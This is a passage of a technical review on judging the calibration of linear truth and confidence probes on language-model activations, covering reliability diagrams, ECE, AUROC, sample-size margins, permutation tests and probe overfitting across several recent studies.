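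The comparison may be unfair to querying, because the probe learned from the dataset's labels and querying did not. Logistic regression tends to calibrate scores for data like its training data, so we should expect the probe to do well on held-out questions from the same dataset. Liu and colleagues acknowledged this and fine-tuned GPT2-XL's own weights on correct question-answer pairs, so that querying also benefited from labels. A probe on the original model was still 1.7 points more accurate than querying the fine-tuned model on BoolQ, but querying the fine-tuned model was 6.9 points better on SciQ and 4.0 points better on CREAK.

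### Forecasts of news events

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) has a much more detailed diagram. The paper's main model is Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which is the open model Qwen3-8B with further training in forecasting. The model reads a question about a news event and some retrieved articles, reasons in writing, and then gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right. The probe predicts whether this answer will be correct, so the same question can have a label of 1 on one run and 0 on the next if the model's answer changes.

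The test set has 302 questions, and the model answered each one ten times, which makes 3,020 cases. The model's stated confidence follows the diagonal fairly well up to 0.5 and falls below it at higher values. Answers with a stated confidence of about 0.75 were right 44% of the time, and those at about 0.93 were right 70%. The probe's points stay near the diagonal over the full range. The probe's ECE is 0.044, against 0.093 for stated confidence.

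Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes on two general-purpose models that had no special training in forecasting:

| Model | Test answers | Probe ECE | Stated ECE | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 3,020 | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 2,960 | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 2,960 | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

None of these probes were recalibrated after training. Still, only the first ECE is below the conventional limit of 0.05, and GLM-4.5-Air's probe is off by about ten percentage points on average.

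The probe's advantage in the first row is smaller than it looks. Both AUROCs are 0.76, so the probe ranks answers no better than the model's stated confidence does. The two differ in the scale of their numbers, and isotonic regression on labelled answers could probably have corrected much of that difference without any access to activations. Sarfati and colleagues also seem to have picked this probe from a grid of 756 (36 layers, three designs and seven reading positions) by its results on the same 3,020 answers, which will have made it look slightly better than it is. For the two GLM models, they chose the probe on separate validation data.

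The GLM probes rank answers better, but part of this advantage may come from text the model has already written. GLM-4.7-Flash often drafts its answer while reasoning, and the probe's input then includes the draft. On the 423 usable cases without a draft, the gain in AUROC was only 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. GLM-4.5-Air sometimes writes a probability within the probe's input. Without those cases, its gain was 0.110 and clearly above zero.

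### How often a model gets a question right

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so whether one answer is correct depends partly on luck. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, therefore had each model answer every question 100 times and used the share of correct answers as the actual value. Their linear probe predicts this share before the model has written anything, using the activation at the last token of the question, averaged across all layers.

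The actual value of a question can now be a fraction such as 0.7, so the dots in the raw scatter plot no longer have to form two strips at 0 and 1, and a perfect probe would put every dot on the diagonal.

Scoring against success rates instead of single answers also changes the Brier score. As with a group of statements that share a score, the expected squared error against single answers is the squared error against the success rate $\mu$, plus $\mu(1-\mu)$. A probe that gives 0.7 to a question with a success rate of 0.7 has a squared error of 0 against the rate, but an expected squared error of 0.21 against single answers. The Brier scores in Yang and colleagues' tables leave out the $\mu(1-\mu)$ term, so they look much better than scores from studies that use single answers, and the two shouldn't be compared. ECE is less affected because it only uses averages within bins.

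The tests covered Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b on seven datasets. The probe's ECE was below 0.05 in 14 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset. Six of the seven exceptions were on AIME, a set of competition maths problems, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. These two datasets are also the smallest. AIME has 90 test questions, an average of nine per bin with ten bins, and GPQA has 348 training questions and 198 test questions.

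One of the 14 good results is a real example of a calibrated but useless probe. The questions in SimpleQA are simple in form but ask for obscure facts, and Qwen3-8B gets only 3.1% of them right. Its probe has an ECE of 0.040 on this dataset, but the rank correlation (the ordinary correlation computed on ranks) between score and success rate is 0.03, so the order of the scores is practically random. A probe can get a low ECE on such a dataset by giving every question a score near zero. Its points would then cluster in the bottom left corner of the diagram, close to the diagonal.

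Yang and colleagues also dealt with the objection about labels more directly than Liu and colleagues had. They asked each model how likely it was to get a question right, and then recalibrated this stated confidence by isotonic regression on the same training questions as the probe. The results for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on three of the datasets show what each method gains from the labels:

| Dataset | ECE, stated (recalibrated) | ECE, probe | Rank correlation, stated (recalibrated) | Rank correlation, probe |
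|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| MATH (maths problems) | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.17 | 0.56 |

The probe is far better than the model's stated confidence at predicting which questions the model will get right, and no recalibration of the stated confidence could make up the difference. ECE alone gives little reason to prefer the probe. Here, at least, the calibration comes from the labels and the ranking from the activations.

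For gpt-oss-20b, by contrast, recalibrated stated confidence had a Brier score as good as the probe's or better on all seven datasets. On MMLU, the rank correlation was 0.51 for stated confidence and 0.28 for the probe. So activations don't always give a better estimate than the model's words. Stated confidence takes more computation, though, because the model has to write out its reasoning and an estimate, while the probe takes less than generating a single token.

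Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used a similar target, the share of correct answers over 50 attempts. They fitted it with ridge regression, a linear probe trained on squared error with a penalty on large weights. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score correlated at 0.80 with success rates grouped into bins. On held-out questions, the best probe's squared error was about 55% lower than that from always guessing the average success rate.

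Miao and Ungar describe the information in the activations as "well-calibrated", but these figures don't establish that, because the correlation would still be 0.80 if every score were half as large. They do report low ECEs, such as 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems, compared with 0.149 for its unaltered stated confidence. But these low ECEs measure the model's stated confidence after they had recalibrated the probe and then added a vector to the activations to push that confidence towards the probe's estimate. The experiment shows that the probe's estimate is useful after recalibration, but not where the raw scores would fall on a reliability diagram.

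### Claims in long texts

*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent counterpart to the GPT-J result for given statements. A model writes a text of up to 512 tokens, and GPT-4o-mini splits it into single claims. A model then processes each claim separately, and the probe reads the activation at one of the claim's tokens. The last token works best. An automatic checker labels each claim by searching Wikipedia or the web.

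This setup lies between the two kinds of target. The claims come from a model's own text, but the probe scores each one as a separate sentence, and the label applies to that sentence. The probe can therefore also score text written by a different model. In one example, a biography describes the linguist Alexander Vovin as a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The checker labeled this claim false, and the probe gave it a score of 0.48.

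Han and colleagues conclude from a plot that the probes are well calibrated for most of the models they tested. AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.76 for Llama models from 3 to 405 billion parameters, so even with good calibration, many of the scores can't have been very decisive. The labels come from a checker that they treat as always right. Where it is wrong, a point on the diagonal shows agreement with the checker rather than with the truth.

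### Does a more complex probe help?

If the relevant information were too complicated for a weighted sum to capture, a classifier more flexible than a linear probe should come closer to the diagonal. The studies that tried this found little benefit.

In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) tested linear and non-linear probes on five open models and kept the linear ones because they performed best most consistently. Yang and colleagues tried two-layer networks and saw no difference. Han and colleagues got slightly better results from boosted decision trees, which combine many small yes-no rules, than from logistic regression.

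How a probe combines several tokens seems to matter more. Sarfati and colleagues compared probes that read activations from a whole stretch of text instead of a single activation. One learns which tokens to give more weight. It separated right from wrong answers well but was consistently overconfident. Another uses how the components of the activations vary together across the text. It separated the answers about as well and was far better calibrated. Two probes given the same activations can therefore produce different diagrams.

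Kale also measured how calibration changes with the time and place of reading. He trained probes on activations from before and after the model had answered, using 1,800 cases in each of three subject areas and keeping 40% of them for testing. The table gives the change in ECE when the best probe replaces the model's stated confidence:

| Subject | Before answering | After answering |
|---|---|---|
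| Factual recall | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Mathematics | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Logic | −0.20 | −0.18 |

In mathematics, the probe hardly improved calibration before the answer. Stated confidence had an ECE of about 0.33 at that stage, so the probe must have been badly calibrated too, even though it raised AUROC by 0.05. Probes were generally better calibrated when they read activations from after the answer. They did best around layers 16 to 24 and often got worse in the last layers. Liu and colleagues read the final layer of GPT-J, but they found no substantial differences in accuracy between layers.

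### What happens on new data?

All the good diagrams so far come from probes tested on data similar to their training data, except that Han and colleagues trained on texts about a range of topics and tested on biographies. On new kinds of data, calibration usually gets worse, and sometimes it fails completely.

The forecasting probe is a mild case. Its ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.064 on questions from Sky Sports and to 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera. It still did better than stated confidence, which had ECEs of 0.089 and 0.178, but an average error of 14 percentage points on the Al Jazeera questions is too large to use the scores as probabilities.

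Sarfati and colleagues found something similar in mathematics. They trained probes on one collection of maths problems and tested them on 580 answers to problems from the AIME and AMC competitions. For the ordinary Qwen3-8B, the probe was clearly better than the alternatives, with an ECE of 0.083 against 0.270 and an AUROC of 0.89 against 0.75. For a version of the model specially trained to state its confidence, the probe still had the higher AUROC, 0.93 against 0.87, but the stated confidence had the lower ECE after recalibration, 0.125 against 0.143. A probe can thus remain very good at ranking answers to new problems while its scores match the true frequencies less closely.

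The worst failures are in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, who trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on all the others. These are some of the Brier scores for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which gets about 49% of TriviaQA, 2% of SimpleQA and 93% of GSM8K (school maths) right:

| Training data | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on SimpleQA | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.138 |
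| SimpleQA | 0.334 | 0.013 | 0.534 |
| GSM8K | 0.292 | 0.604 | 0.036 |
| TriviaQA and GSM8K | 0.115 | 0.040 | 0.037 |
| None (random scores) | 0.275 | 0.313 | 0.312 |

A probe trained on GSM8K and tested on SimpleQA does far worse than random scores. Its result of 0.604 is about the same as giving every SimpleQA question a score of 0.8. The probe trained on SimpleQA fails in the opposite direction. It learned from questions that the model almost always gets wrong, and it does worse than random scores even on TriviaQA, which also tests factual knowledge.

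The most likely explanation is that each probe carries over the success rate of its training data. On a reliability diagram, that would move all the points far above or below the diagonal, and Cox's intercept would be far from 0. We can't tell from the Brier scores alone whether the probes still rank examples correctly.

The same thing can happen with given statements, as it did when Azaria and Mitchell's probes scored too many model-written statements above 0.5. Kale's data have a related problem, because he selected cases so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the total. A probe well calibrated on such a selection would need a new intercept for a model that is right 95% of the time.

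The first of two practical remedies is to train the probe on more varied data. The probe trained on both TriviaQA and GSM8K did nearly as well on each as the probe trained on that dataset alone, and it avoided the collapse on SimpleQA. More varied data may not help on unrelated subjects. On MMLU, adding GSM8K to the TriviaQA training data worsened the Brier score from 0.121 to 0.130 for Olmo and from 0.126 to 0.142 for Qwen3-8B, but improved it from 0.107 to 0.082 for gpt-oss-20b.

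The other remedy is to label a small sample of the new data and recalibrate the probe on it. This helped the medical probes of Mishra and colleagues a lot, but even after Platt scaling, the probes' mean ECE was about three times that of the forecasting probe on familiar questions.

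## What does a flat plot establish by itself?

In a flat plot, the share of true statements is about the same at high scores as at low ones. This looks like a worse failure than poor calibration because recalibration seems unable to fix it. Drawing that conclusion requires first checking that the plot really is flat, which is harder than one might expect.

### Confident scores and bunched scores

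People call two different results flat. Of the five invented probes, probe C gives some statements 0.1 and the rest 0.9, and both of its points lie on a horizontal line at the base rate. Probe B gives every statement 0.5, so its only point lies on the same line. Weather forecasters often draw this line for reference, and *RelDiag*, a plotting tool from the German Climate Computing Centre (DKRZ), includes it as the "no-resolution" line.

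A filter that removes every statement scoring below 0.2 would discard half of the true statements under C and no statements under B. A histogram of the scores distinguishes the two cases, which is a good reason to print one under every diagram.

Probes can easily give confident scores that have no basis. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, wrote statements about invented things that no model can have learned about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They trained three kinds of probe on ordinary true and false statements, using 16 open models, and added a step that let the probe abstain unless exactly one of the two labels fitted. The probes still often labelled the invented statements true or false with confidence. A test set about subjects absent from the model's training data could produce the same spread of scores.

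Scores bunched near 0 and 1 are just as easy to produce. The first part of Burns and colleagues' loss requires only that the predicted truths of a statement and its negation add up to 1, and a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything satisfies it perfectly. They therefore added the square of the smaller of the two scores, which is 0.25 when both are 0.5 and 0 when one of them is 0. This term pushes scores towards 0 and 1 whether or not the direction is related to truth, so a failed probe of this type will tend to look like C.

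When the activations contain no information about the labels, ordinary logistic regression can produce a flat plot like B or one like C. A heavy penalty on large weights shrinks them towards zero, so every held-out statement scores close to the base rate. With a weak penalty, the weights grow large, and held-out statements score near 0 or 1 more or less at random. Which plot appears may therefore depend more on the fitting than on the language model.

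Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't discriminate, and they argue that telling these cases apart requires calibration. But calibration alone isn't enough, because B is perfectly calibrated and its 0.5 is just as ambiguous.

Bunching can also make a result look better than it is. Zhu and colleagues tested eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on MMLU. All of them did only slightly better than guessing, but as size increased, ECE fell steadily and confidence moved into a lower, narrower range. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be more aware of their own limits, but there may be a simpler explanation. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses with about 25% confidence in its answer will have a low ECE even if it can't tell which questions are hard.

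### Axes and scale

Some plots put actual truth on the horizontal axis and predicted truth on the vertical one. The dots then form two columns, one for false statements and one for true ones, and the obvious line to draw connects their mean scores. For probe D, this line rises from 0.46 to 0.54, which looks flat on an axis from 0 to 1, although D has an AUROC of 0.9 and its reliability diagram is eight times as steep as the diagonal.

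The two plots differ because their slopes depend on the spread of the scores in opposite ways. With $r$ for the correlation, $s_p$ for the standard deviation of the scores and $s_y$ for that of the labels (0.5 in a balanced set), the straight lines that fit best have the slopes

$$\text{score against label: } r\,\frac{s_p}{s_y} \qquad\qquad \text{label against score: } r\,\frac{s_y}{s_p}$$

Probe D's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with truth and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the slope is 0.08 when regressing scores on truth and 8 when regressing truth on scores. Probe A has the same correlation but a standard deviation of 0.4, so its slopes are 0.64 and 1. For both probes, the product of the two slopes is $r^2$.

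For a calibrated probe, the slope of label against score is 1, so the slope of score against label is $r^2$. If its scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, $r$ is about 0.58, and the mean score rises from 0.33 for false statements to 0.67 for true ones. Anyone who expects the line to run from 0 to 1 will mistake a perfectly calibrated probe for a mediocre one. Dividing the gap between the means by the standard deviation of the scores makes comparison easier, and gives 1.6 for both A and D.

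According to *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a linear probe for factual questions kept its ranking on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, but its probability scale did not carry over. When scores on new data fall within a few hundredths of each other, a plot with equal numbers of statements in each bin and an axis that covers only the range of the scores will show whether the points rise.

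An accuracy of 50% doesn't show that the plot is flat. A probe that gives every true statement 0.9 and every false one 0.8 labels them all true at the usual cut-off of 0.5, so it is right half the time on a balanced set. Its AUROC is still 1 because every true statement scores higher than every false one.

A curve can also be flat because the labels hardly vary. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each GSM8K problem and used the most common answer's share as the model's confidence. When models without instruction training reasoned step by step, the most common answer was right almost 100% of the time, while confidence was well below that, so accuracy could hardly rise with confidence. A truth probe has the same problem on a test set in which nearly every statement is true.

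### Zero correlation and independence

A correlation of zero rules out only an overall upward or downward trend. Suppose a probe scores 1,000 statements like this:

| Score | Statements | Share true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 250 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 250 | 80% |

The mean score is 0.5 for both true and false statements, so the correlation is 0 and a plot of score against label is flat. The AUROC is also 0.5. Yet labeling statements with extreme scores true and those with middle scores false is right 80% of the time. Something like this could happen if a probe gave very high or very low scores to statements about well-known subjects, and most of those statements in the test set were true. The binned reliability diagram shows this pattern as a U-shape.

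A CORP diagram would not show the drop on the left, because it replaces any fall with a horizontal segment (*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, 2021). The curve would stay at 40% for scores of 0.1 and 0.5 and then rise to 80%.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, defend CORP's assumption that the curve never falls by noting that practitioners routinely dismiss falling curves as artefacts. With truth probes, a falling curve can be real. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used LLaMA-30b to train probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated scientific facts. Accuracy was between 37% and 41% at the three layers tested. Because about half of the test statements were true, accuracy this far below 50% means that statements above the cut-off were true less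 often than statements below it.

A truly flat reliability curve is much stronger evidence than a correlation of zero. If the share of true statements is $\bar y$ at every score, then

$$P(y=1 \mid p) = \bar y \quad\text{and}\quad P(y=0 \mid p) = 1-\bar y \quad\text{for every } p.$$

The label is either true or false, so if the fraction of true statements is the same at every score, the label's whole distribution is too. This means the score and label are independent. A flat plot wouldn't establish independence for an outcome with many values, such as temperature, because the average could be the same at every score while the spread changed.

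Independence also means that true and false statements have the same distribution of scores, so no cut-off, reversal or recalibration can extract information about the labels from the score alone. Scores and labels may still be related within subgroups of the statements. In practice, a plot only estimates the exact curve from a limited number of statements sorted into bins.

### How many statements does it take?

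If scores and labels are independent, the measured values still vary from one test set to the next. For $n$ statements, $n_1$ of them true and $n_0$ false, 95% of the results fall within roughly these distances of zero correlation, of an AUROC of 0.5, and of the base rate in a bin of $n_k$ statements:

$$\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}, \qquad 1.96\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}, \qquad 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\bar y(1-\bar y)}{n_k}}$$

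For balanced sets and ten bins of equal size, this gives:

| Statements | Correlation | AUROC | Share true in each bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.20 | ±0.11 | ±0.31 |
| 400 | ±0.10 | ±0.06 | ±0.15 |
| 1,000 | ±0.06 | ±0.04 | ±0.10 |
| 10,000 | ±0.02 | ±0.01 | ±0.03 |

The second row is a realistic size. Kale compared probe designs on 400 held-out examples per subject.

With 100 statements, a measured AUROC of 0.5 is compatible with a real one of about 0.6, which would be a weak signal. Sarfati and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.587 for stated confidence on forecasting questions from Al Jazeera, which they describe as near chance. An 80% chance of distinguishing such a value from 0.5 requires about 350 statements, half true and half false.

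Because of the error in single bins, a useless probe tested with ten bins of ten statements each will usually produce a jagged plot instead of a flat one. About two times in three, at least one bin will be no more than 20% true or at least 80% true by chance. With so few statements per bin, the plot also depends heavily on the bin edges. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, and got drastically different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins.

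An unbalanced set of statements gives a less precise AUROC than a balanced set of the same size. If only 20 of 1,000 statements are false, the margin for AUROC is ±0.13, which is wider than for a balanced set of 100.

The margins also help interpret results near chance. Levinstein and Herrmann tested their probes on 550 negated statements about companies and got accuracies of 55.5%, 46.0% and 43.1% at three layers. Guessing on 550 statements gives between 45.8% and 54.2% in 95% of cases. The 46.0% is compatible with guessing, and the 43.1% is probably a real reversal. The 55.5% is harder to interpret because they kept the best of ten probes for each layer and dataset, which raises the accuracy expected from luck.

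All of these formulas assume that the statements are independent. Sarfati and colleagues' 3,020 forecasting cases consist of ten answers to each of 302 questions. If half of the answers were right, the margin for AUROC would be ±0.02 with each answer counted separately. It would be ±0.07 if the ten answers to a question always agreed, because there would then be only 302 independent cases. The correct margin lies between these values. The same caution applies to datasets that use each city twice.

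### Permutation tests

A permutation test gets the range of chance results from the data instead of a formula. It keeps the scores fixed, shuffles the labels among the statements, and recomputes the AUROC, repeating this a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an AUROC at least as far from 0.5 as the original.

Suppose six statements, sorted from lowest to highest score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means true. The true statement has the higher score in eight of the nine true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Three 1s and three 0s can be arranged in 20 ways, and four of these give an AUROC at least this far from 0.5 (two near 1 and two near 0). The p-value is therefore 4/20, or 0.2, so with six statements even an AUROC of 0.89 is weak evidence that the scores track truth.

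The test can only find what its statistic measures. For the U-shaped probe, a permutation test on AUROC would find nothing. A test on resolution, the variance of the bins' shares of true statements, would find the pattern easily. With $K$ bins, the average resolution over all shuffles is

$$\frac{K-1}{n-1}\,\bar y(1-\bar y)$$

which is 0.0005 for three groups and 1,000 statements. The U-shaped probe has a resolution of 0.09, or 180 times as much. The formula also shows why a useless probe hardly ever has a measured resolution of zero. With ten bins and 100 balanced statements, its average is 0.023.

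Shuffles have to preserve the structure of the data. If a set contains each city once with the right country and once with a wrong one, labels should swap only within each pair. For repeated answers to the same question, it makes sense to move each question's ten labels as a block.

A high p-value doesn't prove that scores and labels are independent, because most weak probes will produce one on a small test set. A better way to support the claim that a plot is flat is to decide beforehand on the smallest AUROC that would matter, say 0.58, and then check that the confidence interval around the measured value is entirely below it. A measured AUROC of 0.5 passes this check with 1,000 statements split evenly between true and false, but fails with 100.

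### Consistency bands

*Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) proposes a way to show on the diagram how far chance could move the points. The basic version treats every score as the correct probability. It gives each statement a new random label based on its score, so a statement that scores 0.7 is labelled 1 with probability 0.7. Redrawing the diagram for many sets of random labels gives a range for each bin, centred on the diagonal. Points outside this range are evidence against calibration.

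Dimitriadis and colleagues adapted the idea to CORP and call the result a consistency band. They distinguish it from a confidence band, which lies around the measured curve and shows where the real curve could be. Their 2023 paper uses consistency bands by default because the usual question is whether chance alone could explain the curve's distance from the diagonal.

A band around the diagonal tests whether scores match the observed shares of true statements, not whether the plot is flat. At C's score of 0.1, with 500 statements, the 90% band runs from about 0.08 to 0.12. The observed share is 0.5, so C fails the test. B passes because its point is in the middle of its band, even though neither score is related to the labels. A test for flatness needs a band around the horizontal line at the base rate, which the shuffled labels from the permutation test provide.

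If the scores cover only a narrow range, both bands may contain the same points. Suppose a probe's scores are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and 100 statements are split into five bins. If the probe is calibrated, the bins should go from 42% true to 58% true, but each has a margin of about ±22 points. The plot is therefore compatible with both perfect calibration and no relationship between score and truth. You would need about 600 statements to tell the two apart reliably. If calibrated scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1, a couple of dozen would be enough.

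CORP is weakest on flat curves. Because its curve can't fall, it tends to turn random ups and downs into a slight rise, even for a useless probe. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, it estimated the real curve better than ordinary binning in nearly every setting, but a very small number of fixed bins did slightly better when the curve was almost horizontal. Dimitriadis and colleagues also use resampling for confidence bands, because their large-sample formulas assume that the curve rises. If a plot might be flat, four or five wide bins and a permutation test are a better choice.

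### From the score to the model

A flat plot shows that the probe's score does not track the truth labels on this kind of statement, provided that there are enough statements, the axes are suitable, and a test that would catch a U-shape finds none. The language model may still hold information about truth.

The score is a single number computed from thousands of components, and it doesn't change when an activation moves at right angles to the truth direction. The toy probe had the weights (1, 0.4), so moving an activation by (0.4, −1) changes its score by 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. If true and false statements of some new kind differed only along that line, their scores would have the same distribution and the plot would be flat, but a probe with weights (0.4, −1) could separate them perfectly. With 4,096 components, there are 4,095 independent directions that don't affect a probe's score.

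Levinstein and Herrmann's company statements come close to a real example. At layer 56 of 60, their earlier probes were 46.0% accurate on negated company statements, which is compatible with guessing. They then trained new probes on data that also included the affirmative company statements and some negated scientific facts. At the same layer, the new probes were 62.9% accurate on the same negated statements. The activations had not changed, so the earlier result can't have meant that they contained no information about whether these statements were true.

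## Could the fault lie in the probe or in where it reads?

Levinstein and Herrmann's retrained probes picked up a signal in activations where their earlier probes had found none, so the earlier probes were at fault. A signal can also be hidden by too few training statements, the wrong layer or token, a change of prompt between training and testing, or labels scrambled by a coding error. Quick tests can tell most of these problems apart, and the quickest is to draw the plot for the probe's own training statements.

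### The plot on training data

On the statements it was fitted to, logistic regression can't produce a flat plot with spread-out scores. Write $z_i = w \cdot h_i + b$ for the weighted sum of training statement $i$ and $p_i = \sigma(z_i)$ for its predicted truth. The derivative of the statement's loss with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i - y_i$. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to the offset and every weight are zero:

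$$\sum_i (p_i - y_i) = 0, \qquad \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,h_i = 0$$

Multiplying the first equation by $b$, taking the dot product of the second with $w$, and adding the results gives $\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,z_i = 0$.

Now fit Cox's calibration regression to the same statements, with $c$ as the slope. Its minimum has to satisfy

$$\sum_i \big(\sigma(a + c z_i) - y_i\big) = 0, \qquad \sum_i \big(\sigma(a + c z_i) - y_i\big)\,z_i = 0$$

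The values $a = 0$ and $c = 1$ solve both equations, and there is no other solution unless all the scores are equal. The slope on the training data is therefore 1, whereas a flat plot would have a slope of 0. If another slope fitted the labels better, multiplying the weights by it would have improved the probe, so the fitting would already have done it. *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (Edlinger, van Smeden and colleagues, 2021) notes that this holds by definition for any ordinary logistic regression on its own data.

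The argument holds only if the probe has an offset, no penalty on large weights, and a finite best fit. A penalty shrinks the weights below the values that best fit the labels, so the slope on the training data is above 1. Poulis and colleagues used a penalty and no offset, so their probes need not have a slope of exactly 1. But because they centred the activations, scores and labels must still be positively correlated on the training set once the fit has converged, unless every score is the same.

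If a training plot is flat but its scores are spread out, something is broken. The optimiser may have stopped far too early, or the plotting code may pair activations with the wrong labels or load activations from a different layer than the one the probe was trained on. If every training score is about 0.5, the regularisation penalty may be too heavy, or the labels may have no linear relationship to the activations.

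### More components than statements

A good training plot is much weaker evidence. Poulis and colleagues' cities probe has 4,096 weights and was trained on 1,116 statements. Requiring a weighted sum of 5 for every statement labelled true and −5 for every statement labelled false gives 1,116 equations in 4,096 unknowns. As long as no statement's activation is a weighted sum of the others, these equations have an exact solution whatever the labels are. Centring also requires the weighted sums to average zero, but adjusting the two targets can achieve this if at least one statement is labelled true and at least one false.

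Separation is possible even with more statements than components. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) describes Thomas Cover's result that, in large problems, a linear boundary can almost always separate random balanced labels when there are fewer than twice as many examples as components. With 4,096 components, that covers up to about 8,000 statements, more than the 6,084 in Azaria and Mitchell's whole collection. If 90% of the labels are the same, the limit rises to about 16,000. Real activations only roughly meet Cover's assumptions about how the data are distributed, but few truth datasets are anywhere near large enough to make such separation unlikely.

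Once the labels are separable, the weights grow without limit, as they would in the toy example without a penalty. Cox's slope is then useless on the training data. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) reports inflated and unstable slopes at an AUROC of about 0.995, before separation is complete.

A perfect training plot next to a flat held-out plot therefore indicates overfitting. The probe has found a direction that fits chance patterns in its training set. Milder overfitting produces a held-out slope between 0 and 1. *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this slope to measure overfitting.

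Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, derive a formula that connects the two cases. It assumes that the components of the activations are independent and normally distributed, and that the labels follow a logistic model with true weights $w_\star$. If $\theta$ is the angle between $w_\star$ and the fitted weights $\hat w$, the share of true statements at score $p$ is

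$$P(y=1 \mid p) = \mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\lVert w_\star\rVert}{\lVert \hat w\rVert}\cos\theta \cdot \text{logit}(p) + \lVert w_\star\rVert \sin\theta \cdot Z\right)\right]$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable that stands for everything the probe's direction misses. When both weight vectors have a length of 2, statements with a score of 0.9 turn out as follows:

| Angle between fitted and true direction | Share true at a score of 0.9 |
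|---|---|
| 0° | 0.90 |
| 60° | 0.68 |
| 80° | 0.56 |
| 90° | 0.50 |

At 90°, the term with $p$ disappears and the share is 0.5 at every score, as it is for probe C. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is nearly always within two degrees of perpendicular to any given direction, so a probe fitted to pure noise will give very close to the same result.

A probe can still work when it is trained on fewer statements than the activations have components. Poulis and colleagues' cities probe reached a nearly perfect AUROC on held-out statements because the difference between true and false city statements is large. At layer 25, the spread along the probe's direction made up 17% of the variation in the activations. In a harder task that required counting, it made up only 1.1%, and a signal that weak is much easier to lose among chance patterns in a small training set.

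*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) shows that the contrast-consistent probes of Burns and colleagues overfit. A probe that scores every statement 0.4 gets a loss of 0.2 under their method, and the trained probes sometimes had a higher loss on test data. They often scored both "yes" and "no" as true answers to the same question, or both as false. The cleanly separated scores shown in the original paper came from training data. Test accuracy was still high because the method combines the two scores, and the more confident one was usually right.

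A probe that memorises can even produce a falling plot. A random split of Marks and Tegmark's cities set can put the true sentence about Chicago in the training set and the false one in the test set. A probe that has learned to associate Chicago with "true" will then score the false sentence too high. Keeping both sentences on the same side of the split prevents this.

One can test whether more data would help by training the probe on 100, 200, 400 and 800 statements and checking whether the held-out AUROC is still rising at 800. A stronger penalty on the weights may also help, but only if it changes their direction. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) shows that logistic regression goes from overconfident to underconfident as the penalty grows. A penalty that only shrinks the weights can therefore improve the calibration of an overconfident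 probe, but it doesn't change how the probe ranks the statements, so a flat plot stays flat.

### Layer and type of task

A probe with plenty of data will still fail if it reads a layer where the model hasn't yet worked out whether the statement is true. Poulis and colleagues tested this by training a separate probe at every layer of four models, two from the Llama family and two from the Gemma family, with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used nine tasks of increasing difficulty, with between 1,000 and 2,000 statements each. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, fall into three patterns:

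| Task | Example | Held-out result |
|---|---|---|
| F0: one fact | "The city of Paris is in France." | nearly perfect from layer 4 |
| F1: negated fact | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | nearly perfect in early to middle layers |
| F2: two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | as F1 |
| F3: counting over two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | as F1 |
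| F4: counting over five cities | the same with five names | late, AUROC about 0.8 |
| F5: two counts over six cities | two in Germany and one in Greece | late |
| A1: one operation | "37 + 15 = 52." | late, about 0.65 at layer 12, good by layer 25 |
| A2: two operations | "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48." | late, true and false overlap at layer 25 |
| A3: three operations | "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13." | late, even more overlap |

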